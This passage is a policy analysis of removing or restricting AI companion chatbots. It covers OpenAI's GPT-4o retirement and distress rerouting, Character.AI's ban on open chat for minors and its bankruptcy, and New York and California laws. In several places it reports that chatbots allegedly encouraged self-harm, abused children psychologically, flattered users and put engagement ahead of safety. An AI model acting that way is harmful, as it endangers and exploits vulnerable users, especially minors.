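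The harm can be just as concentrated. If the old model contributes to a serious crisis in one in 200 of the thousand attached users and one in 100,000 of the million or so others, it contributes to about five crises in the first group and ten in the second. The attached users then account for a third of the crises. All these figures are invented, but the people who still chose GPT-4o in February were a self-selected group who had paid for it and had chosen it over a newer default model every day for months.

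TechRadar's interviews show what an attached user stood to lose. A woman called Mimi said that Nova, the companion she had created with GPT-4o, helped her reconnect with people, look after her home and start new projects. She also accepted that the model had flaws and real risks. The plaintiffs blame deaths on the same warmth that helped her, so the small number of remaining users can't show whether the retirement did more good than harm.

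### Restriction by detected distress

OpenAI tried to protect vulnerable users without taking GPT-4o from anyone by rerouting some conversations. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, it announced that it would soon send conversations showing signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had chosen.

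By 27 September OpenAI was testing the system, which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Software checks each message, and if one touches on a sensitive or emotional topic, another model writes the reply. The user's chosen model can return for the next reply, and the user keeps the account and the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT tells users which model is answering only if they ask.

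The Decoder noticed that between the two announcements the trigger grew from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic. The change matters little to someone who uses ChatGPT to write code, but emotional topics make up most of a relationship with a companion. A user who mentioned a bad day to a warm, familiar character might get a more careful answer that seemed to come from a stranger, then hear from the familiar character again in the next message. Replika's users had suffered something similar when refusals came in their companion's voice.

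Paying subscribers were angry that they couldn't turn the switching off or easily see when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" in a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In Wu's collection, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand opposed rerouting or other changes to the model's behaviour. A short notice beside the reply would have prevented much of this anger with almost no effort. The notice could say which model was answering without giving a diagnosis, which would address the argument for staying silent because a person in crisis may react badly to being told that software has judged them unstable.

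On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster everyday model, and began sending distressed conversations there because it now handled them as well as the slower reasoning model did. By December the company had stopped sending sensitive messages to reasoning models, partly because the newest everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, handled them better, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

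### What OpenAI measured

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives OpenAI's estimates of how many users are at risk and how much the retraining helped. Poor replies here fall short of guidelines OpenAI wrote with mental health experts. The automated score is the share of good replies in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of each kind.

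| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Poor replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Poor replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% (psychosis or mania) | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
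| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

Each week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same number show signs of heightened attachment, and the two groups partly overlap. These figures show how many troubled people use ChatGPT, but they can't show how many of them it made worse.

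The clinicians' ratings are the best guide to the safety improvements that GPT-4o's remaining users missed. If the new model gave 52% fewer poor replies about suicide, GPT-4o gave about twice as many, except where ChatGPT rerouted messages. That is a real drawback of bringing the old model back. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), an analysis of Japanese users' posts, includes a warning that attachment may push companies to keep older models running despite known safety weaknesses.

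The clinicians also saw a smaller improvement than OpenAI's other measures imply. OpenAI had estimated that August's GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version then cut the remainder by 65%, it should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26). The clinicians found only 39% fewer. The conversations they rated were unusually difficult, which may explain much of the gap, but bad replies do the most damage in difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

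The results also suggest that the timing of a withdrawal matters. In August OpenAI moved everyone, without notice, from GPT-4o to a model that replied well in only half of the company's hardest tests on emotional reliance. By October that share had risen to 97%. The first removal therefore prevented less harm than the same removal would have two months later. A company that plans to withdraw a companion for safety reasons should first check that the replacement is much safer.

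Retraining can be fairly precise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's score for emotional reliance rose by almost 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of its other safety scores, for subjects such as harassment and hate, moved by less than 0.1. The tests scored only the model's replies, so they did not measure whether users liked the new model or whether their lives improved.

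### How often a flag would be right

Any restriction based on detected distress depends on the detector's accuracy, and most alarms for rare conditions are false. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users would correctly flag 1,350 people, miss 150, and wrongly flag 9,985. About 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

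If *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. The 90% and the 1% are assumptions worth varying, because OpenAI has given no such error rates for its router in these announcements.

| Detector, per million checked | At risk | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
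|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users; catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Users; catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Users; catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,500 | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Messages; catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

If a company widens its trigger, as in the third row, the detector could find 75 more people at risk but wrongly flag nearly 40,000 more who are not. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Such messages are even rarer than users at risk, so a system that judges single messages, as ChatGPT's router does, needs a lower false alarm rate to be equally reliable.

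False alarms also add up over time, because OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users each week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors would be concentrated among certain users. A novelist who writes about suicide, or a widower who talks about his wife most evenings, might be flagged every week, while most users never were.

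### Mild and severe responses

Although the flag is wrong seven times out of eight, it raises the chance that a user is at risk from 0.15% to 12%, about an eightyfold increase. Whether the company should act on it depends on how the action would affect the 9,985 users flagged wrongly as well as the 1,350 flagged correctly.

With 7.4 wrong flags for every right one, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each person at risk more than 7.4 times as much as it hurts each person flagged by mistake. A change of tone can do that. The novelist gets a more careful reply and a helpline number, and is perhaps irritated for a minute, while someone planning suicide gets a reply that doesn't go along with the plan. Even if that makes a difference for only one in a hundred of the 1,350 people correctly flagged, about 13 people might be safer, while about 10,000 would be briefly annoyed.

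A mild response still has drawbacks, especially for a companion user who gets it every evening. A company can reduce them by keeping the character's name, memory and manner and changing only what it says about the dangerous subject.

Loss of access would almost certainly fail the same test. Nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk would lose a companion, and some would grieve as Replika's and Soulmate's users did. The 1,350 would not clearly benefit either. A person with suicidal thoughts who suddenly loses a main source of comfort may be in more danger that night, and cutting off someone who is emotionally dependent causes the distress that defines the dependence. A better detector would not justify cutting off access if doing so harms even the people it correctly identifies.

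According to ConsumerAffairs, some plaintiffs in the November 2025 lawsuits ask that ChatGPT end conversations in which users discuss self-harm and alert emergency contacts as soon as someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Explicit statements are easier to detect than general distress, so more than 12% of flags would be correct. An alert might also save a life, which justifies many mistaken ones. Ending the conversation is harder to defend, because it removes the chance to keep the person talking and point them to help.

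Human review can make a serious response more accurate. If trained reviewers read all 11,335 flagged conversations, confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones would remain, making 71% correct. At ChatGPT's size, that would mean reviewing about nine million conversations a week, many of them among people's most private. A smaller companion company could manage the workload more easily, but its users would have the same reason to object to strangers reading their chats.

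A company may not need a detector just to adjust its model's tone. Once OpenAI's everyday model could handle distress as well as its slower one, the company could give the more careful reply to anyone who seemed upset, and a mistaken guess did the user very little harm. The detector still matters for steps that would be absurd to take with everyone, such as alerting a relative, and a 12% success rate is too low for those steps.

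## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI restricted chat by age, whereas OpenAI tried to detect distress in individual messages. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with its characters, by 25 November. Adults kept the full service, and the company gave minors other things to do on the platform. Millions of minors used Character.AI, but nobody appears to have published a study of how the change affected them.

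### Four weeks to the cut-off

Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for teenagers. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and promised to lower the limit over the following weeks. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the company announced the change in the app, on its blog and in forums, and gave users lists of mental health resources and other online communities for teenagers. Users of Soulmate and GPT-4o had less warning.

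The phase-down began with a two-hour daily limit, which was most abrupt for the heavy users who most needed a gradual change. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites company figures that put average use at between 75 minutes and two hours a day, so the limit would have changed little for a typical user. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports of 14-year-olds who spent more than seven hours on the service in a single day. A teenager who did that every day would have lost more than five hours immediately and then had four weeks to give up the other two.

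To identify minors, Character.AI began with its own software, which estimated age from the kind of character a person chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. TechBriefly's *Character AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reports that the company also planned to use outside identity-checking services such as Persona, and to fall back on face scans or government ID if doubt remained.

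Letting adults prove their age makes mistakes about them easier to correct. Suppose a service has 10 million adults and 2 million minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The software would flag 500,000 adults, who could get their chats back by proving their age, and miss 200,000 minors, who could keep chatting. Adults who didn't want to hand over an ID would still lose their companions.

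Under-18s could still create images and reread their old conversations, and the company promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General describes one of the new features, Stories, as letting minors choose and set up scenarios between AI characters. Because the characters talk to one another instead of to the teenager, Stories keeps the personas and the fiction but removes most of the relationship. The ban therefore combined a restriction on an at-risk group with a targeted design change.

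Kentucky alleges that Stories still showed minors explicit and romantic scenarios. If so, the company had reduced the risk of attachment but not minors' exposure to sexual content. Character.AI responded that it had gone "much further than the law requires", according to LegalReader. In the same statement, the company described the ban as covering users in the United States, although eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the 25 November cut-off in its guide to the app.

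### The pressure on the company

Character.AI had strong reasons to impose the ban regardless of its effect on net welfare. The best-known lawsuit against it concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide minutes after exchanging messages with one of its chatbots. Two Texas families accused the service of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17, in one case by encouraging self-harm. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, was investigating seven companies, including Character.AI, over their chatbots' effects on children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had written to the leading AI companies, promising to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

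The company cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in chats, and Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that it had also received feedback from safety experts and parents. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, had seen teenagers use the chatbots for hours and said "This wasn't a very hard decision", according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Hours of use are weak evidence of harm, since a teenager can spend just as long on a video game or a novel, but they do show how much time the ban would leave some teenagers to fill.

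Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step" but did not change the design features that make people, including adults, dependent. She was in effect asking for targeted design changes. A ban has advantages for a company facing lawsuits, because it can announce one in a day and a court can easily understand it, while a redesign takes months and people can dispute whether it worked. But someone who turned 18 the week before the cut-off kept access to a product the company considered unsuitable for 17-year-olds.

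### What teenagers used the characters for

The best evidence on teenagers' use comes from before the ban. Blake and colleagues observed Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat platform, for eight months and analysed 4,172 members' introductions. Half gave an age between 13 and 17, 17% gave an adult age and a third gave none, so minors made up about three-quarters of those who stated an age. Among the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character.

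The researchers then read 148 posts in which under-18s described their characters or asked for changes to the service. They sorted the motives into restoration (comfort and reassurance), exploration (inventing stories and trying things out) and transformation (working out who they are). One person could have all three motives. For example, a 14-year-old made characters for roleplay, went to them at other times "to rant and vent", and sometimes "created chaos with them".

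Much of this was writing. A 14-year-old who loved theatre built a troupe of travelling actors, and others used the characters to find ideas for stories on Wattpad, an amateur fiction site. Some said the characters had improved their writing, though nobody tested this. About 15% of the 13- to 17-year-olds mentioned a mental health concern in their introductions, and 3% mentioned loneliness. The true shares are probably higher, because few people tell strangers everything in an introduction. Even so, the ban seems to have taken a creative hobby from many teenagers to protect a smaller number from a harmful relationship.

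Members favoured some kind of age limit. In March 2025 they held a poll, with about 4,000 votes, on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. The results ranged from 13 to 17, with 57% choosing 17 and 6% choosing 13. Most voters therefore wanted supervision for younger teenagers, which the company could have offered instead of removing chat for everyone under 18.

Compulsive use is far more prominent in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025), which surveyed 344 Character.AI users in January 2025. Bhat judged that 77% described a loss of control over their use, and that 30% described extreme sexual roleplay or scenes that re-enacted past trauma. The survey did not ask for ages, so it can't show how common these experiences are among teenagers. Bhat recruited through two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to quit Character.AI, so these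 shares are surely higher than among ordinary users.

Estimating net welfare would require knowing how many people the chatbots helped to open up to others and how many they kept away from others. Bhat grouped both experiences under one theme, which covered 64% of respondents. One respondent reported both, saying that a character had helped them talk about their fears and that they no longer tried talking to real people.

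Some respondents wanted to quit but couldn't. One had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it, and anyone who tried to delete an account saw a message about losing "the love that we shared". These users might be relieved if the company cut them off. But another respondent said of the chats, "it kept me from hurting myself some nights", and losing them could be dangerous for that person.

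Young people also seek this kind of help from other companies' chatbots. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) summarises a JAMA Pediatrics study, which found that the share of young people asking AI chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a year. The study covers chatbots in general, so it can't show whether Character.AI's users moved elsewhere. But a teenager who could no longer confide in a Character.AI chatbot probably knew someone who was already confiding in another chatbot.

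### The warning about sudden loss

Eleven days before the cut-off, KQED reported that Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but feared that some children would be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost a companion too quickly. She said they might feel "like their best friend just died", and that many parents had no idea how attached their children were. She asked California's public health department to tell parents to watch for changes in the following weeks. The department did not answer KQED's questions about whether it would.

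Setzer's history shows why the warning is plausible. He became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later understood this partly as grief. A single case can't show whether the attachment or its interruption did more damage, but it suggests that a company can't assume removing access ends the danger.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than a sudden stop, but argued for a slower reduction. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence. A slower reduction prolongs whatever harm the chats do, and neither Torney nor Character.AI had trial evidence on which speed was best. His other two proposals avoid that trade-off, because a company can help parents and refer children to clinicians however quickly it reduces access.

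Teenagers' accounts resemble those of adult Replika and Soulmate users. According to WDEF, a 13-year-old spoke of "losing the memories I had with these bots", and another teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." A third had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were out of reach. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, said that trouble logging off meant the technology was working as designed, not that something was wrong with the teenager. Like the forum posts in the MIT analysis, these accounts can't show how common such reactions were among minors.

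### Evasion and moves to other apps

A teenager who wanted to keep chatting after 25 November could pose as an adult or switch to another service. Blake and colleagues noted that before the ban, it was easy to sign up with a false age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that the new age checks drew questions within a day of the announcement. A year later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general still considered the limits incomplete and possible to get around, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). None of these sources quantifies the evasion.

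Several related figures have been published, but none gives that number. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* that Character.AI held more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million were registered to minors. Those are the minors the company knew about, and successful evaders would be among the other 19 million. About a tenth of accounts were registered to minors, while three-quarters of the Discord members who stated an age were minors. Many minors may therefore have registered as adults, but teenagers may also be more likely than adults to join a Discord community and give their age there.

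KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) puts Character.AI's monthly users at about 12 million in October 2026, at least 2 million of them children. Those children could have been using Stories, so this figure doesn't measure evasion of the ban either. Blake and colleagues report over 20 million monthly users before the ban. Even if both counts used the same method, the fall might be due to the ban, cuts to the product or competition from other chatbots.

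Teenagers who evade the ban can end up worse off than if there were no ban. Character.AI previously gave minors a more limited version with fewer chat styles, but a 15-year-old who passes as 25 gets the adult version. Moving to an app with weaker safeguards has the same effect.

Suppose 100 teenagers lose chat, and each would have suffered one unit of harm by keeping it. If 30 of them move to a product twice as harmful, 60 units of harm remain and the ban has prevented 40. If 60 move, 120 units remain and the ban has increased total harm. In general, if a share *s* of users move to a product *r* times as harmful, the ban reduces harm only if *s* × *r* is less than 1, so when the new product is twice as harmful, fewer than half of users can move. If most teenagers went to a general assistant that handles distress better than Character.AI did, *r* would be below 1 and the ban would reduce harm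 even if everyone moved.

Nobody seems to have measured *s* or *r* for this ban, or its effect on teenagers' wellbeing or their contacts with crisis services. The company's own records would be misleading, because a teenager who can no longer chat there sends it no more messages about self-harm, whether they have recovered, become worse or moved to another chatbot.

National statistics would not settle the question either. If a tenth of American teenagers had lost chat, and their contacts with crisis services had risen by a third as a result, the total for all teenagers would have risen by only about 3%. A change that small is hard to tell from ordinary variation, so the absence of a visible spike is only weak evidence that the ban did no harm.

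### A trial the phase-down could have included

Staging and randomising the removal would have been a small change for Character.AI, because it already planned to leave minors with some access for four weeks. It could have randomly divided their accounts into three groups.

| Group | Daily limit during the phase-down | Chat ends |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The same for every user | 11 November |
| Late | The same for every user | 25 November |
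| Late, personal limit | Falls each week by a quarter of the user's own usual time | 25 November |

Each group would answer a short survey three times, at the start, just before 25 November and in January, covering loneliness, mood, sleep, time with friends and use of other chatbots. Comparing the early and late groups between 11 and 25 November would show what losing chat does in the first two weeks, including how many teenagers moved to other chatbots. After that, comparing the two late groups would show whether a more gradual reduction helps, as Torney expected. Under the gradual schedule, someone used to seven hours a day would get about five in the first week, three and a half in the second and under two in the third, instead of dropping to two immediately.

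With 5,000 answers per group, the survey could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. Crises are rarer, so detecting a change in them takes many more people. If 0.15% of teenagers contacted a crisis service in a fortnight, the company would need about 110,000 teenagers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.20%. It had enough accounts, but it would have had to ask for parents' consent, and Torney pointed out that many parents didn't know their children used chatbots. Families who agreed would differ from the rest. The company should also have left teenagers with recent signs of self-harm out of the trial and arranged individual help for them.

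The main weakness of staggered dates is that the comparison ends once everyone has lost access. Keeping chat open for one group until the spring would have solved this, but it would have exposed children for months to a product the company had judged unsuitable for them. Researchers could instead have followed and compared users who were 17 at the cut-off and users who were 18. The two groups are similar in most other ways, and the 17-year-olds would have gone without chat for an average of six months before they turned 18 and regained access.

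### Bankruptcy and a second loss

On 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it told users that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It also linked to support resources and reminded users that they could export their data.

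Colin Adams, the new chief executive, blamed the company's failure on legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' fear of litigation, according to KQED. The company had settled several families' lawsuits earlier in the year. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. So safety concerns hastened the failure, but the company might have failed even if its product had been safe.

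The company put its platform up for auction together with its users' accounts. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the proposed terms did not restrict how a buyer could use or resell private conversations (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed only weeks earlier. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the firm's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

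Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s do not pass to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, as the states wanted, but it also looks like a second removal for the same teenagers. In November 2025 they lost the ability to continue their conversations but could still reread them. They now stand to lose the old chats and the characters they made, unless they export them in time. In the announcement, the company did not explain what would happen to the accounts left behind or offer these teenagers any particular support.

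If no buyer had come forward, all 12 million users would have lost the service at once, without anyone weighing the benefits against the harms. An assessor who compares removing a product with leaving it alone tends to assume that the product will survive, which is often wrong for a young company. Suppose that a companion app has a 20% chance of closing in any year and that, if it stays open, a quarter of its users leave by choice, about the rate in the year-long panel of adult Character.AI users. Each year, a user then has a 20% chance of losing the app involuntarily, a 20% chance of leaving by choice and a 60% chance of staying and facing the same odds the next year. Each user therefore has an even chance of eventually losing the app involuntarily, even if the regulator does nothing.

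On those invented odds, users would eventually have faced half of the transition harm of a removal today anyway. The removal brings that harm forward and takes away the benefits and harms of the time in between. A planned removal could be easier on users than a collapse, because a company with money can pay for clinicians and a slow reduction, while a bankrupt one may offer little more than a page of links. A regulator could require companion companies to set aside money for notice, data exports and referrals while they are still solvent.

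The ban could also end for commercial reasons. Character.AI adopted it voluntarily, and the states warned the court that a buyer could reverse it. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the company's safety standards, but where no law requires the ban, minors will depend on the new owner to keep that promise.

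## New York's law against companion features for minors

Character.AI's age limit was voluntary, but from 1 January 2027 a New York law will bind any company that offers a conversational chatbot to people in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. Unlike Character.AI's ban, the law lets minors keep using a chatbot if the company removes twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for them. How much of the companion experience minors still get will depend on how the attorney general and the courts interpret the twelve short clauses that list those features.

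### Which chatbots and which users

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes general chatbots like ChatGPT as well as companion apps like Replika.

The law exempts three kinds of chatbot: customer-service bots, tools for efficiency, research or technical help, and systems that a business uses internally. The first two lose the exemption if they can respond on topics outside their purpose, so a company can't exempt a general assistant by marketing it as a research tool. The law has no exemption for therapy or social skills practice, so a practice tool has to follow the same twelve rules as a romantic companion.

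A company may offer the forbidden features only to users it has verified are adults. Anyone who skips the check gets the minors' version (Gioino, 2026, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*). Users can't pass the check just by stating that they are over 18. The company must offer at least two methods, one of which either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards.

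This default extends the restriction beyond registered minors to anyone who refuses or fails the age check. About a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to registered minors. On a service with the same mix, if a fifth of the other users refused or failed the check, 18 people in every 100 would lose the features in addition to the 10 minors. Some of the 18 would be teenagers who had lied about their age, whom the rule is partly meant to catch. The others would be adults who failed the check or refused it to protect their privacy.

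The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company can't avoid liability with a waiver in its terms of service. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, and it applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose a chatbot sends New York minors a million replies a day and one in 10,000 contains flattery. If each of those replies counted, the company would commit 100 violations and risk up to $2.5 million in penalties every day. A court probably wouldn't count violations that way, but a cautious lawyer might still tell the company to remove any feature that could be covered.

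### The twelve features

The features fall into six groups.

| Group | What the chatbot may not do | Main harm targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming human (two features) | Suggest that it is a human, living or feeling character, or mislead minors about being a machine | Attachment that rests on a false belief |
| Relationships (two) | Claim or imply a personal, professional or authority role, or simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general lists | Emotional dependence and misplaced trust |
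| Flattery and opinion (two) | Flatter the user, or present its output as personal opinion or emotional appeal | Uncritical agreement and pressure to stay |
| Emotional questions (one) | Ask about the user's feelings unprompted | Drawing out confidences |
| Memory (one) | Use health or personal information that is more than twelve hours old or comes from an earlier session | Deepening attachment and exploitation of private details |
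| Dangerous content (four) | Promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, encourage secrecy or isolation, produce sexual material, or put engagement ahead of safety | Direct injury |

Users lose the least from the restrictions in the dangerous-content group, since few people will miss a chatbot that encourages a child to hide self-harm from adults. But a company worried about "facilitating" alcohol use might refuse to tell a 17-year-old how to look after a drunk friend.

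The rule against seeming human could remove many more benefits, because it covers any "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or has feelings. A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it is a real girl in Ohio clearly breaks it. Read literally, the rule also bars a chatbot from playing Juliet for a drama student or an irritated supervisor for someone rehearsing a difficult request. That reading would bar much of the storytelling that teenagers did on Character.AI, and even the practice chatbot Noora, whose statements suggest human feelings. A company could argue that a scene labelled as roleplay doesn't suggest the chatbot itself is the character. The attorney general could settle this with a regulation allowing labelled roleplay.

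Forbidding claims of friendship or romance targets emotional dependence most directly, but it probably also removes the most short-term comfort, judging by the short experiments on loneliness in adults. The ban on professional and authority roles takes away less benefit, because a chatbot can still suggest a training plan without calling itself the user's running coach.

The flattery rule could make chatbots more useful for practice, which needs honest feedback. But another clause forbids output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, and that includes honest feedback such as "I thought your second attempt was better." Companies can probably rephrase such comments as assessments. Without a definition of flattery, though, a cautious company might also remove honest praise.

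### Questions and memory in a crisis

Two of the rules could interfere with safety. One, the ban on unprompted emotional questions, should stop a chatbot from opening a conversation by asking whether the user is lonely tonight. But people in danger often hint instead of saying so. If a girl mentions in passing that she won't be around for her exams, a good teacher would ask what she meant. The law allows a chatbot to ask such questions only as a "direct response to a user prompt", and it is unclear whether this one would count.

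The memory rule is stricter than its twelve-hour limit suggests, because it also covers anything from an earlier session, even one that ended ten minutes ago. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine, Monday's message would make that question an emergency. The New York rule bars the company from letting the chatbot use that message, and the law contains no exception for safety.

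A practice tool would also lose the user's goal and the record of the last attempt, if those count as "matters personal to the user". Users might get around this by pasting their own notes into each new session, since the chatbot would then be receiving the information anew. This workaround would be equally useful to a diligent student and a teenager determined to rebuild a companion.

The privacy gain is smaller than the governor suggested. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes her as saying that chatbots would no longer be able "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The clause restricts the use of that information, so a company could store it and still comply. An exception for safety warnings and for goals the user has chosen to save would restore most of the lost benefit. It would not cover the birthdays and confidences that make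 a companion feel like an old friend.

### Ban or redesign

*New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026) described the bill as a ban on companions for everyone under 18. Supporters talked about features instead. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quoted James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigned for children's safety online, as saying that "those harmful features will be outlawed in New York". State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, called it "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children".

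The law affects some products much more than others. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework will hardly notice it. Replika would lose its persona, affection, relationship and memory, so for its younger users the law amounts to withdrawing the product. Hochul seems to intend this, since she said minors would lose access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

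Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, objects mainly to the law's vagueness. She told the Associated Press that several categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Vague wording makes removal more likely. A company that can't tell which replies are legal may find it cheaper to shut minors out altogether, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat, even though the law doesn't require it.

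In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank before Hochul signed the bill, Ambrose (2026) criticises state proposals that rely on age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and recommends targeted safeguards and parental controls. New York's law mixes the two approaches, targeting particular features but relying on age checks to do so.

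The law also does not address the harm that the transition could cause. Companies have nine weeks between signature and enforcement, but the law does not require them to warn children during that time. A 14-year-old could open the app on New Year's Day and find that an AI friend of two years no longer has a name or any memory of them.

### California's audits and the federal bill

California's new law relies more on assessment than on a list. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The office of Senator Padilla, one of its authors, calls it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family is suing OpenAI. Companies must assess a companion chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. According to a digest of the bill that CalMatters published before the final amendments,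 the law would start on 1 July 2027, and companies would have to complete the assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

The law also has some fixed rules, which limit minors' time with chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Alerts might save lives, but they might also lead teenagers to say less. Teenagers often fear that a professional they tell about self-harm will call their parents, and they could easily come to fear the same of a chatbot.

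OpenAI supported the law, which could mean that it is workable or that it requires little of OpenAI. The law's effect depends heavily on the auditors. DanvilleSanRamon reports that in the same week, Newsom signed two bills setting standards for auditors and a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16.

New York's list of forbidden features takes effect sooner and is harder to game, because a company can't choose a test that favours it. But it gives companies no way to show that a forbidden feature is harmless or useful. California's approach can adapt as evidence improves, and auditors could in principle examine the benefits a safeguard removes as well as the harms it prevents. An assessment that covered only risks would favour removing any feature whose benefits hadn't been measured.

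Congress may go further than either state. The GUARD Act would bar AI companions for minors, make companies tell users of all ages that a chatbot is neither human nor a professional, and add criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad.

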